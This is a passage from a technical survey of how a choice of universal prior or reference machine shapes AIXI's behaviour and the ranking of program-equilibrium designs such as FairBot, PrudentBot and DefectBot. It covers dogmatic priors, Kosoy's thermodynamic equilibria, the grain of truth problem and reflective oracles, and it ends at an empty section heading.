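Leike and Hutter proved a similar result for an agent that acts alone in an unknown environment over many steps. They studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward under a universal mixture of environments. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Their proof starts with any computable policy π, however foolish, and any universal mixture ξ. It then defines an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but pays nothing for ever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

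ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps some positive weight.

An agent that follows π never finds evidence against ν, since ν and ξ produce the same observations on that path. Its belief in ν therefore stays at 1/(1+ε), and it expects at most ε/(1+ε) from deviating, which is about 0.0099 if ε is 0.01. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from following π, following π is the only optimal choice. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior. If, for example, π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior does the same and earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2.

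The result also undermines Legg and Hutter's intelligence score, the model for the designer's formula V(p). For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal prior gives it a score within ε of the maximum. If we fix AIXI's policy, some other prior gives it at most ε and the best policies at least 1 − ε. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective. They also construct a prior under which every policy is equally good for an agent with a limited lifetime. This prior's reference machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so the actions have no effect on the expected rewards.

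Leike and Hutter show that every policy meets even the weaker standard of Pareto optimality, which requires that no other policy do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any rival policy, there is a "buddy environment" that rewards the original policy and punishes the rival at a point where the two differ. In a program game, ServantOfX plays this role for X.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture. For each environment, it gives most of the weight to a copy that behaves the same way under π but punishes every deviation from it. We can do the same in a program game by pairing each counterpart q with a copy that treats X as q does and defects against every other design. If the copies have nearly all the weight, X ranks first as long as it earns clearly more than 1 point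 on average from the original counterparts.

Leike and Hutter note that the threat fails when AIXI cares only about its next reward and its task is to predict a sequence, because a later punishment cannot deter it. A one-shot program game is just as short, but the threat can still work there because the counterpart reads the design before moving and can punish it at once.

The usual remedy for bad priors is more exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests Thompson sampling, where an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. This helps an agent that can learn from its mistakes, though Leike and Hutter warn that one exploring agent must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A designer who gets only one submission can explore only by arranging trial meetings before submitting.

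### Restricting the choice to natural machines

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural and consider excluding them by fixing a reference machine and admitting only machines with short translators to and from it. A dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) bits to run the ordinary machine, but for the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic one, the translator has to describe π, or ServantOfX in the two-bit construction.

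A limit on translator length would therefore protect a designer from machines that favour a long and arbitrary program, but much less from a machine that favours DefectBot, which takes very few bits to describe. Most designs that a designer seriously considers are simple, so the limit leaves many of the contested rankings open. Leike and Hutter also point out that the limit only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

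*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would see as an obvious common choice. It argues that the specific choice makes little difference if the machine has short interpreters for the other machines that matter. That is reasonable for bounds on learning, where a short interpreter adds only a small constant. Agreeing on a machine would also stop two designers from disagreeing merely because they measured length differently. But a 12-bit command was enough to put DefectBot ahead of PrudentBot, so arbitrary details of even a sensible agreed machine could decide that comparison.

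It is also hard to say what makes a machine natural. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers a sequence that has so far contained only zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations, the second program is shorter. Unless we have a principled reason to prefer the ordinary machine, Solomonoff prediction gives us no reason to expect another zero.

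Sterkenburg adds that the theory's justification applies equally to all universal machines. Any argument for choosing one must come from elsewhere, and it looks much like an argument for a particular inductive bias, an assumption about which patterns to expect. For example, a designer who knows that people will write the counterparts in JavaScript can sensibly use it as the reference machine, even if it is no more natural than Lisp.

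A stricter reply is to accept only conclusions that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this approach to a theory based on algorithmic probability, and notes that theorems in algorithmic information theory already work this way. In program games, this standard leaves almost no basis for choosing between designs. If one design earns less than another against even one counterpart, a machine with a short enough code for that counterpart will rank it below the other. Such a counterpart exists for any two modal agents that behave differently, by Barasz and colleagues' theorem.

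The results that hold for every choice of reference machine are guarantees against all counterparts. For example, FairBot and PrudentBot never receive the sucker's payoff. DefectBot has the same guarantee, so a designer cannot use this standard to decide whether to cooperate.

### Averaging over machines

Another way to avoid choosing a machine is to average over all of them, giving unnatural ones little weight. Müller tried to find such weights through a random walk that stays among universal machines. After reading one random bit, a machine acts on the remaining input like some other machine, which then reads another random bit, and so on. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, they could serve as the weights. The machine that prints a million coin tosses on reading 0 would get very little weight, because other machines would rarely lead to it.

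The walk does not settle into stable frequencies. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which the walk moves from the i-th machine to the next with probability 1 − 2^−i, so a walk that starts on this chain has at least a 28% chance of staying on it for ever. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but relabelling the outputs of every machine in such a set by a computable rule gives another set that works just as well and favours different strings.

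Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the reference machine will face the problem that strings can be relabelled. In a program game, the strings are counterparts' source codes, so a relabelling might swap the code of CooperateBot with that of a program that cooperates only with one particular design. The mathematics of the random walk does not determine which labelling is right.

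A designer could instead put a prior over the machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that putting a prior over all universal machines produces exactly the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. Averaging over machines is therefore equivalent to choosing a single ordinary Solomonoff prior, and the designer still has to choose the weights.

A plain average over a few real languages could still guard against the quirks of any one of them, but only to a limited extent. Suppose that nine of ten equally weighted languages match the earlier example, and the tenth treats FairBot the way the two-bit construction treated X. Programs that cooperate only with FairBot then have 7.5% of the total weight, and FairBot gains 0.15 points on PrudentBot, which is more than enough to overturn PrudentBot's lead.

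### Treating the machine as an assumption

Neth and Sterkenburg both doubt that a universal prior can replace substantive assumptions about the world. Neth shows that two common defences of Solomonoff's method conflict. The first is that priors based on different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate, and the second is that we can approximate the method with something computable. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, so two computable approximations may rule out different sequences. They can then fail to converge however much evidence they share.

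This dependence on the machine causes no new trouble for subjective Bayesians, who regard a prior as a statement of someone's beliefs and do not expect everyone to agree. Sterkenburg reaches a similar view from machine learning, arguing that every method we can run has an inductive bias and that thinking hard about that bias is more helpful than trying to approximate universal prediction. The advice to approximate also gives almost no guidance, since any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and limits. For example, a designer who enumerated programs of up to two bits on the machine built for X would find only ServantOfX.

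A designer who accepts that the prior is subjective states beliefs about counterparts directly. The designer estimates how common conditional cooperators are likely to be, using evidence such as past tournaments where it exists, rather than counting how many bits FairBot takes. Wolfram's finding that different classes of simple machine produce different winners is another reason to do this. Program length can still set the weights of counterparts for which the designer has no evidence.

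It also helps to identify the belief each recommendation depends on. For example, PrudentBot's lead over DefectBot depends on how common conditional cooperators are compared with programs that reward DefectBot's exact text. Someone who disagrees can then dispute that belief without first disputing the choice of programming language. This seems the most useful of the replies, though it means giving up the original hope that simplicity alone would supply the prior.

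### How much priors matter in practice

The constructions above show what an extreme prior can do. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, measured the effect of more ordinary priors in repeated games. Their agent saw its opponent's moves but not its code. It started with a list of ten possible opponent types, which always included the true one, and updated its beliefs after every round.

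The researchers used 78 two-player games in which each player has two actions, including 21 where the players agree on the best outcome. The researchers tested ten priors with three families of types, including evolved decision trees and evolved neural networks. The agent played each game ten times against each of three kinds of opponent. Randomly generated types played for 100 rounds, and the other two kinds, which learned from the agent's behaviour, played for 10,000. For the learning opponents, the researchers left out games in which the opponent has one action that is always better, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

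The agent usually identified the opponent's true type in fewer than 20 rounds, and often within three to five. The prior still affected average payoffs in the long run, and many of the differences were statistically significant. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors can lead to different opening moves. The opponent adapts to those moves and the agent responds, so the match can settle into a different pattern even after the agent has identified the opponent's type.

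The effect of the prior depended on the planning horizon, the number of future moves the agent considered. An agent with a long enough horizon could recognise a bad opening and steer the match towards higher payoffs, which reduced the effect. But a moderate increase in the horizon sometimes made the effect larger. An agent with a short horizon may open the same way under every prior, because the types differ only in what they do later. An agent that looks a little further ahead acts on those differences, but does not look far enough to repair a bad start. The computation also grows exponentially with the horizon.

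Some priors had consistent effects. One gave more weight to types against which the agent could earn a lot, and it regularly raised the agent's payoffs compared with a uniform prior. Another favoured types that would themselves do well, and it raised the opponent's payoffs and the total. A prior concentrated on a random half of the types made no consistent difference. The researchers suggest that optimism helps because the agent opens in a way that suits a favourable opponent and quickly corrects itself if the opponent is of another type.

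None of the ten priors was based on program length, so the study does not show how much the reference machine would matter in these games. It does show that a prior can have a lasting effect through the opening move alone, even when the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers and the agent soon identifies it. In a one-shot program game, the submitted design is the designer's only move, so a designer who expects many conditional cooperators cannot revise the design after meeting other kinds of programs.

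## When the other designer reasons the same way

A designer who works through these calculations should expect that the other designer may have done the same. The counterpart would then be the result of careful reasoning, so a prior over random short programs would describe it badly. As before, program-game results without a named author are short, unpublished derivations.

### Adding designed counterparts to the prior

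Suppose that with probability λ the counterpart is a designed conditional cooperator, which cooperates with FairBot and PrudentBot but defects against DefectBot. Otherwise it is a draw from the simplicity prior. In the earlier example, CooperateBot has weight a = 1/16 and FairBot has weight f = 1/4096. FairBot earns 2 points more than DefectBot from a designed cooperator, so its overall lead is

2λ + (1 − λ)(2f − 2a).

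This is positive once λ exceeds about 1/17, so a 6% chance that somebody built the counterpart to cooperate conditionally puts FairBot ahead of DefectBot. Under the prior alone, FairBot trailed by 0.12 points.

The total of the weights matters here, although it did not affect the earlier rankings. The programs in the example use only about an eighth of the available weight, and the figure of 1/17 assumes that the rest belongs to programs that treat FairBot and DefectBot alike. If the example listed every possible counterpart, rescaling the weights to add up to 1 would raise a to about 1/2 and the threshold to about 1/3.

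PrudentBot leads DefectBot for every λ, by 2λ + (1 − λ)2f points. When λ is 1%, the lead is about 0.02 points, roughly forty times the lead under the prior alone.

Designed cooperators also make the choice of programming language less important. In the earlier example, adding one obscure 12-bit command put DefectBot ahead of PrudentBot. A 1 in 4,000 chance that the counterpart is a designed cooperator is enough to put PrudentBot back ahead. On any reference machine, DefectBot can earn at most 4 points more than PrudentBot against a program drawn from the prior, so PrudentBot is always ahead once λ exceeds 2/3.

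But a designer cannot assume that the other designer will cooperate. Let r be the probability that a designed counterpart is a conditional cooperator, and suppose that all other designed counterparts are DefectBots. If half of all counterparts are designed, FairBot does better than DefectBot only if r is above about 1/16. Two designers choosing between these programs can therefore both submit FairBot or both submit DefectBot, and in either case each choice will be correct given the other.

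If PrudentBot is also available, it is no longer stable for both designers to submit DefectBot. Even if every designed counterpart is a DefectBot, PrudentBot earns (1 − λ)2f more than DefectBot because the prior still contains a few conditional cooperators. This tiny lead is as fragile as before, but it shows how a small chance of meeting a random program can help two careful designers cooperate.

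### Best replies to best replies

A designer could also reason in steps, finding the best reply to the prior, then the best reply to that program, and so on. In the example, PrudentBot is the best of the named designs against the prior. Which reply to PrudentBot the designer chooses next depends on how the designer breaks ties.

| Counterpart | Designs that earn the most against it | Shortest of these |
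|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | FairBot, PrudentBot (3 points) | FairBot |
| FairBot | CooperateBot, FairBot, PrudentBot (3 points) | CooperateBot |
| CooperateBot | DefectBot, CliqueBot, PrudentBot (5 points) | DefectBot |
| DefectBot | All except CooperateBot (1 point) | DefectBot |

A designer who always picks the shortest of the tied programs goes from PrudentBot to FairBot, then to CooperateBot, and then to DefectBot, and stays there. In moving to FairBot, the designer drops PrudentBot's test for unconditional cooperation because nobody at that step expects to meet a CooperateBot. Moving to CooperateBot drops all the remaining tests, and DefectBot exploits it. If the designer instead breaks ties by payoff against the original prior, they choose PrudentBot at every step. Keeping some weight on the prior therefore preserves safeguards that look useless against the program expected next.

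Some sequences of best replies never settle. Let X₁ cooperate only with the exact text of X₂, X₂ only with that of X₃, and X₃ only with that of X₁. The programs can refer to each other this way using the same kind of self-reference as CliqueBot. Against X₁, X₂ earns 5 points and every other design earns at most 1, so X₂ is the only best reply to X₁. Likewise, X₃ is the only best reply to X₂, and X₁ to X₃. On a reference machine that gives X₁ three quarters of the weight, the best reply to the prior is X₂, and the sequence then cycles through X₃, X₁ and X₂ forever.

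Best replies also tend to be much longer than the programs they answer. Some counterparts copy the design's move only after finishing a computation y, so a perfect design would cooperate with them if and only if y halts. Suppose a design that always halts does this correctly for every y of up to n bits. We could then use it to find which of these computations halt, run those to the end, and print the first string that none of them prints. No program of n bits or fewer prints that string.

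A design that handles all computations of up to n bits, together with a description of n and a fixed set of instructions, can print something that no program of n bits or fewer can print. The three together must therefore take more than n bits, so the design needs at least about n − 2 log₂ n bits, apart from a constant. To handle all computations of up to 1,000 bits, it needs roughly 980 bits, and its text weight is at most about 2^−980. So a designer who expects the counterpart to be a random short program may submit a program that another designer with the same prior had almost ruled out.

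### An equilibrium between t-bit programs

A designer can avoid choosing how many steps to take by looking for a pair of distributions that are already good replies to each other. In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, Kosoy (2015) proposed such an equilibrium for programs that read each other's code. Each player submits a string of t bits, which runs as a program for up to t steps, takes the other player's string as input, and may toss coins.

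In a "thermodynamic equilibrium", each player chooses program q with probability proportional to e^(V(q)/T), where V(q) is the program's expected payoff against the other player's distribution and T is called the temperature. When T is high, payoffs hardly affect the choice, and when it is low, players almost always choose programs with close to the highest payoff. Kosoy also considers the limits of these equilibria as T falls to zero.

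At a very high temperature, all strings of t bits are about equally likely. If the machine ignores any bits after the end of a program, a given ℓ-bit program appears at the start of a fraction 2^−ℓ of the strings, so its probability is about 2^−ℓ. Each designer therefore faces a simplicity prior, limited to programs that fit within t bits. As the temperature falls, both designers respond more sharply to payoffs and to each other's responses.

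Kosoy believes that a pair of DefectBots is not an equilibrium in the zero-temperature limit. A commenter asked what had inspired the approach, and Kosoy replied that some programs do as well against DefectBot as DefectBot itself does, but better against other programs. A small model shows how this can undermine defection. Suppose both designers use the same distribution over DefectBot and a conditional cooperator that is k bits longer. If c is the cooperator's share, its expected payoff is 2c higher than DefectBot's, so

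c/(1 − c) = 2^−k · e^(2c/T).

At high temperatures, the cooperator's share c is close to 2^−k and almost everyone defects. As T falls, even a tiny payoff advantage raises c, which increases the advantage further. Below a temperature of about 5.4 · 2^−k, the equation has no solution with a small c, so the population must mostly cooperate. With k = 8, this threshold is about T = 0.02, and between there and about T = 0.23 the population can either mostly defect or mostly cooperate. If the cooperator were 1,000 bits longer than DefectBot (k = 1,000), the population could still mostly defect until T fell below 10^−300.

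Cooling also removes some of the programs that made rankings depend on the reference machine. For example, a program that cooperates only when its opponent's text exactly matches DefectBot's earns 0 against DefectBot, while most programs earn 1. In a population of mostly DefectBots at T = 0.02, this difference lowers the program's share by a factor of about e^50.

But many pairs of programs that cooperate only occasionally are also equilibria. Kosoy describes a "p-cliquebot", which cooperates with probability p if the counterpart's code begins with the p-cliquebot's own code and otherwise defects. With the usual payoffs, two copies each earn 1 + 3p − p² points, which is 3 at p = 1, 2.25 at p = 1/2, and only about 1.03 at p = 0.01. Anyone who switches to a different program gets at most 1, so even the pair that cooperates one time in a hundred is an equilibrium. According to Kosoy, these pairs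 remain equilibria at zero temperature whenever p is above zero.

### Removing the endless threats

Kosoy compares a p-cliquebot to an infinite tower of threats. The program threatens to defect unless its counterpart cooperates with probability p and makes the same threat, and so on. If the tower had a top, nobody would have a reason to make the highest threat, so nobody would have a reason to make the one below it, and so on down. Kosoy's fix, the metathreat hierarchy, builds the tower one level at a time.

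Level 0 is the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a level-1 strategy specifies how likely a player is to cooperate in reply to cooperation and in reply to defection, and the player uses m coin tosses to randomize. The players' strategies keep responding to each other's moves, and the payoff is the long-run average. Level-2 strategies respond to level-1 strategies in the same way. Each strategy must have at least one reply that it could give to every move, so that the long-run average does not depend on the starting moves.

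Kosoy believes that level 1 has only one zero-temperature equilibrium when m is large. In this equilibrium, both players always cooperate after cooperation, and they cooperate after defection with probability 2^−m, the smallest nonzero chance that m coin tosses allow. This leads to permanent mutual cooperation. Oesterheld's later ε-grounded FairBot follows the same rule, with ε equal to 2^−m.

The result depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. In the reply explaining the thermodynamic approach, Kosoy noted that mutual cooperation must have a higher payoff than the average of exploiting and being exploited. With payoffs of 5 and 0, that average is 2.5, below the 3 points for mutual cooperation. If the payoff for exploiting were 7, the average would be 3.5 and the forgiving strategies would no longer be an equilibrium.

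The repair removes the link to program length. At a very high temperature, all permitted level-1 strategies are about equally likely. When m is large, most of them cooperate close to half the time in reply to either move, because their responses to the many coin sequences average out. Under a simplicity prior, by contrast, most programs ignore their counterpart, and almost none of the rest reason about it. The metathreat hierarchy may be a reasonable account of what two careful designers would do, but it does not show that a simplicity prior would lead them to do it.

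Kosoy presents the post as an informal summary of work in progress. Standard fixed-point theorems show that these equilibria exist at every temperature and in the zero-temperature limit. The claims about DefectBot and the unique level-1 equilibrium are conjectures, and the post does not prove that p-cliquebots survive. It also leaves open whether higher levels eventually give the same equilibria and whether their outcomes are efficient, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Paul Christiano asked whether the idea differs from "proper equilibrium", an existing concept in which players make mistakes less often when those mistakes lower their payoff more. Kosoy thought it plausible that the two coincide at zero temperature.

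### The grain of truth problem

Kosoy's equilibrium assumes that each designer already responds to the other's actual distribution. Players might instead reach an equilibrium by learning, if they play the same game many times and see each other's moves. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule, and choose the best reply. If their beliefs are compatible with the strategies in use, they eventually predict each other accurately and play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching alone.

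The usual way to satisfy this condition is for each player's prior to give positive probability, however small, to the other's true strategy. Kalai and Lehrer called this a grain of truth. A simplicity prior may lack it even though it gives every program some weight, because the other player is also choosing a best reply to a broad prior, and that best reply may not be a program.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a particular round, or until the other player defects, and then always defect. Whatever weights the players put on these strategies, the best reply is also one of them, so both players have a grain of truth. Eventually, they either both cooperate forever or both defect forever. If we add tit-for-tat to the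 set, it no longer contains the best reply.

Adding the missing reply does not solve the problem, because the enlarged list usually has a new best reply that is missing from it, as the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) explained in a post about this work. This is the repeated-game version of the growing sequence of best replies among program designers.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) shows why the problem is widespread. Suppose both players in matching pennies, where one wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, can learn to predict every strategy in some set. For any deterministic strategy s in the set, the opponent has a strategy that anticipates s and beats it in every round. If the set is symmetric and includes simple variations, such as swapping heads and tails, it also includes this winning strategy. The player using s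 could then learn to predict the winning strategy and would stop playing s, so s cannot be optimal.

Randomizing does not help the player, because a random strategy is a best reply only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are too. Nachbar proves that, for matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many other games, no beliefs allow players both to learn every strategy in such a set and to find a best reply within it. For example, if the set contains all strategies below some limit on complexity, the best reply exceeds the limit. Nachbar's published version (1997) says that each player then chooses a strategy the other was certain would not occur.

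*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the result to players who settle for nearly optimal replies. Nachbar calls the strategy that defeats s its "evil twin". The program that cooperates with everything except X plays a similar role in program games. He also connects the problem to the statistician Philip Dawid's observation that a Bayesian who considers a broad range of processes ends up with a prediction method more complicated than any of them.

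The same argument explains why the best reply to a prior over all computable strategies is not computable. Suppose some program computed the Bayesian player's moves in matching pennies. Another program could run it, see its next move, and beat it every round. But the prior covers all computable strategies, so the Bayesian player would give this second program positive probability, learn to predict it, and start winning, which contradicts its losing every round. A Bayesian player with this prior therefore gives probability zero to another player of its own kind.

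No program is best against every counterpart, so designers choosing programs face the kind of choice Nachbar's theorem describes. The theorem does not directly cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is always the better move in a single round, but the tit-for-tat example shows that the problem can arise when the game is repeated.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove a negative result that does not depend on the players' priors. They change each payoff in matching pennies by a small random amount known only to the player who receives that payoff. A rational player randomizes only when both moves have exactly the same expected payoff. For instance, a player who expects heads with probability 0.127 would randomize only if the payoffs satisfied one exact equation, and the probability of drawing such payoffs is zero.

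The players therefore almost never randomize. But if both predicted each other well, the one about to lose would switch moves. Foster and Young show that, whatever learning rules the players use, at least one never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers patient players as well as those who care only about the next round.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that players need to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. Norman shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, where players want to settle on the same option. Two designers choosing between FairBot and DefectBot face a problem much like a coordination game, so Nachbar's theorem does not by itself rule out learning to cooperate.

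### Reflective oracles

Giving the Bayesian player more computing power does not help if its opponents get the same power. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program stops. It cannot do this for programs that use the oracle themselves, since such a program could use the oracle to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by sometimes answering at random.

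Each question to the oracle is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The program may use the oracle too. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. When a program might never stop, the oracle can assign the probability of that happening to either output, as long as its answers remain consistent.

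A program can ask a reflective oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. A definite yes or no would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random. The randomness also limits what can be learned from the oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that nobody can use a reflective oracle to solve the halting problem.

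They then construct a class of players that contains its own best replies, in three steps:

1. Take all programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle, and let the oracle assign any probability lost to endless loops. Every program then has a complete set of probabilities for its moves, which other programs can estimate by asking the oracle about different values of p.
2. Give each program T a weight such as 2^−K(T). The resulting mixture, after the oracle has filled in the missing probability, is itself something that a program with the oracle can compute.
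3. To choose between two moves, write a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2, where V₁ and V₂ are the moves' expected values on a scale from 0 to 1. Ask the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and play the first move if it answers yes.

For example, if the moves are worth 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the player chooses the first move. If the moves are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal. The best reply is therefore a program in the same class. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains, each Bayesian player then has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian players of equal power.

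Nobody can build an exact reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show how to approximate one. Their algorithm lists all possible questions and searches for consistent answers to the first question, then the first two, and so on, with increasing precision. At stage k it runs the programs for k steps, checks the answers against the results, and backtracks if they conflict. Each answer eventually stops changing, which makes the oracle limit-computable, but the algorithm cannot determine when an answer is final.

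The 2016 paper gave this construction for two possible moves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, extends it to any finite number. It also gives a full proof that Bayesian players in a known repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper required the players to know that their opponents are Bayesian, but this proof does not.

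The construction avoids Nachbar's impossibility result because some strategies in the class randomize in ways that no deterministic strategy in the class can match. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because it requires payoffs to be changed by arbitrary real amounts, whereas here the oracle can make the values of two moves exactly equal.

Players who do not know the game can still fail to reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two such players in matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could easily do better, but neither player experiments because both have dogmatic priors, which predict zero reward after any deviation. If the players use Thompson sampling, which sometimes acts on less likely hypotheses, their strategies become close to best replies.

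All these results assume that the players share one reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and hard to justify in the real world, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Whether builders with different oracles or priors would make compatible agents is a separate question.

### Predicting oneself along with the other players

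*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, also builds on reflective oracles, but its agent predicts its own actions as well as what it observes, whereas the Bayesian players above predict their surroundings and treat their own choices as separate. The agent's hypotheses are whole "universes", each containing the agent, its environment and any other agents, and simpler universes start with more weight.

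Meulemans and colleagues call the predictor behind this agent a reflective universal inductor. It has to cover universes that contain other agents using the same kind of prediction, so the grain of truth problem arises again, this time with the agent itself among the things to predict. They show that their agents have a grain of truth and that the agents' hypotheses still include every computable universe.

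These agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, which is not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. In it, each agent acts in the way that is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Identical agents can therefore cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's.

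### From repeated play to a single submission

With reflective oracles, two players can hold the same broad simplicity prior, respond optimally to it, and still assign each other positive probability, so mutual reasoning need not lead to a contradiction. This result does not determine which program a designer should submit, because the convergence theorems describe what happens after many rounds of observation.

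Convergence over many rounds does not guarantee cooperation. In Leike and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players with a grain of truth may settle on permanent defection. Players who use the oracle only to choose the best move in a single round will both defect, however well they predict each other, because defecting yields a higher payoff against either move. Cooperation becomes a best reply only if the other player's move depends on the design, as it does when both sides submit programs. Many pairs of programs are then in equilibrium, including two DefectBots.

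Players who learn from moves can also predict everything that happens and still be wrong about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, which matters in a program game. PrudentBot defects against designs that would cooperate with DefectBot, and TrollBot rewards designs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, even if no DefectBot ever appears. A designer could learn how common such counterparts are by submitting various designs and recording the results, but would learn much less by watching one design play the same opponents.

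Critch and colleagues raise a more basic objection to assuming that designers are in equilibrium. They argue that designers cannot choose best replies if they cannot foresee how two given programs will play against each other. Their results on proof-searching programs show how easily intuition fails even in a single game.

Repeated play also requires much less prior belief in the true opponent than a single program game does. A prior weight of 2^−1000 can be enough in repeated play, because the players have time to learn. In a single program game, a counterpart with that weight changes a design's expected payoff by at most 5 · 2^−1000 points. For FairBot to overtake DefectBot in the example, the designer must already give designed conditional cooperators a probability of about 1/17.

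## Whether independently built agents end up compatible

Two builders who never communicate can each submit the program that scores best under their own simplicity prior. When the programs meet, they may turn out to be identical, they may differ and still cooperate, or they may clash and leave both builders worse off than necessary. (Examples below without a named author are short derivations, not published results.)

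Identical programs don't guarantee a good outcome. Two DefectBots earn 1 point each, and so do two naive copiers.

The builders also cannot count on choosing the same design. In the earlier example, PrudentBot led DefectBot by only about 0.0005 points, and one obscure command in the language could reverse the order. A small difference between the builders' languages could therefore lead one to submit PrudentBot and the other DefectBot. If each language independently ranks PrudentBot first with 90% probability, the builders cooperate 81% of the time. Languages with a shared origin would tend to have the same quirks, which could raise that figure towards 90%.

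### Two languages and two cliques

A preference for short programs makes independently built CliqueBots somewhat more likely to match. Optional spaces and comments add length, so two builders who look for the shortest CliqueBot in the same language will both leave them out. But they may still write different programs, because a CliqueBot that tests whether the two texts are equal may be exactly as long as one that tests whether they differ. The shortest CliqueBot also differs between languages.

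Two such programs, clique A and clique B, might take 20 and 22 bits on the first builder's machine, but 22 and 20 bits on the second builder's. If each builder is sure the counterpart is one of the two, the first builder gives A four times the weight of B, and so expects 0.8 · 3 + 0.2 · 1 = 2.6 points from submitting A and 1.4 from submitting B. The second builder expects 2.6 points from B and 1.4 from A. The first builder therefore submits A and the second submits B, both programs defect, and each builder gets 1 point.

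A larger difference in length only makes the builders more confident. With a gap of 10 bits, each would expect 2.998 points and still get 1. The invariance theorem limits how much a program's length can differ between the two machines, but any difference that reverses the order of A and B is enough to cause the clash. Learning each other's language might not help. If each builder predicts the other's choice from the other's machine, the first switches to B, the second to A, and their designs are incompatible again.

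Suppose the same builders consider behavioural designs. The first builder's language has a built-in proof search, which makes FairBot short. The second's has a built-in command for running other code, which favours the ε-grounded FairBot. The table shows the payoffs for ε = 0.01, with the first builder's payoff first.

| First builder submits | Clique A | Clique B | FairBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
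|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clique A | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.04, 0.99 |
| Clique B | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1.04, 0.99 |
| FairBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 0.99, 1.04 | 0.99, 1.04 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If both builders choose a behavioural design, each earns 3 points, whichever designs they choose. They don't have to agree on a language, or even on whether to use proofs or simulation.

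### Why different cooperators accept each other

Oesterheld proved that four robust cooperators cooperate with one another. They are FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, a version of PrudentBot, and CIMCIC, a program from Critch, Dennis and Russell that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the counterpart's. No program can do better against any of the four than mutual cooperation, so every pair is also an equilibrium.

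The proof that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other uses Löb's theorem in the same way as the proof for two FairBots. If FairBot can prove that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's move.

CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here. By definition, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates if CIMCIC does, and this is the implication that CIMCIC looks for.

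The theorem requires the same limits as before. ε must be positive but low enough that nobody can profit from the unconditional cooperation, and θ, the probability of defection against DefectBot that PrudentBot requires, must be at most 1 − ε.

Two ε-grounded FairBots don't need the same ε to cooperate. One can even have an ε of zero, as long as the other's is positive. An agent with an ε of zero is a naive copier, which would loop forever against a copy of itself but cooperates with an ε-grounded FairBot.

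Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, so the earlier doubt about whether PrudentBot can be a real program also applies here.

### Where cooperators fail to fit together

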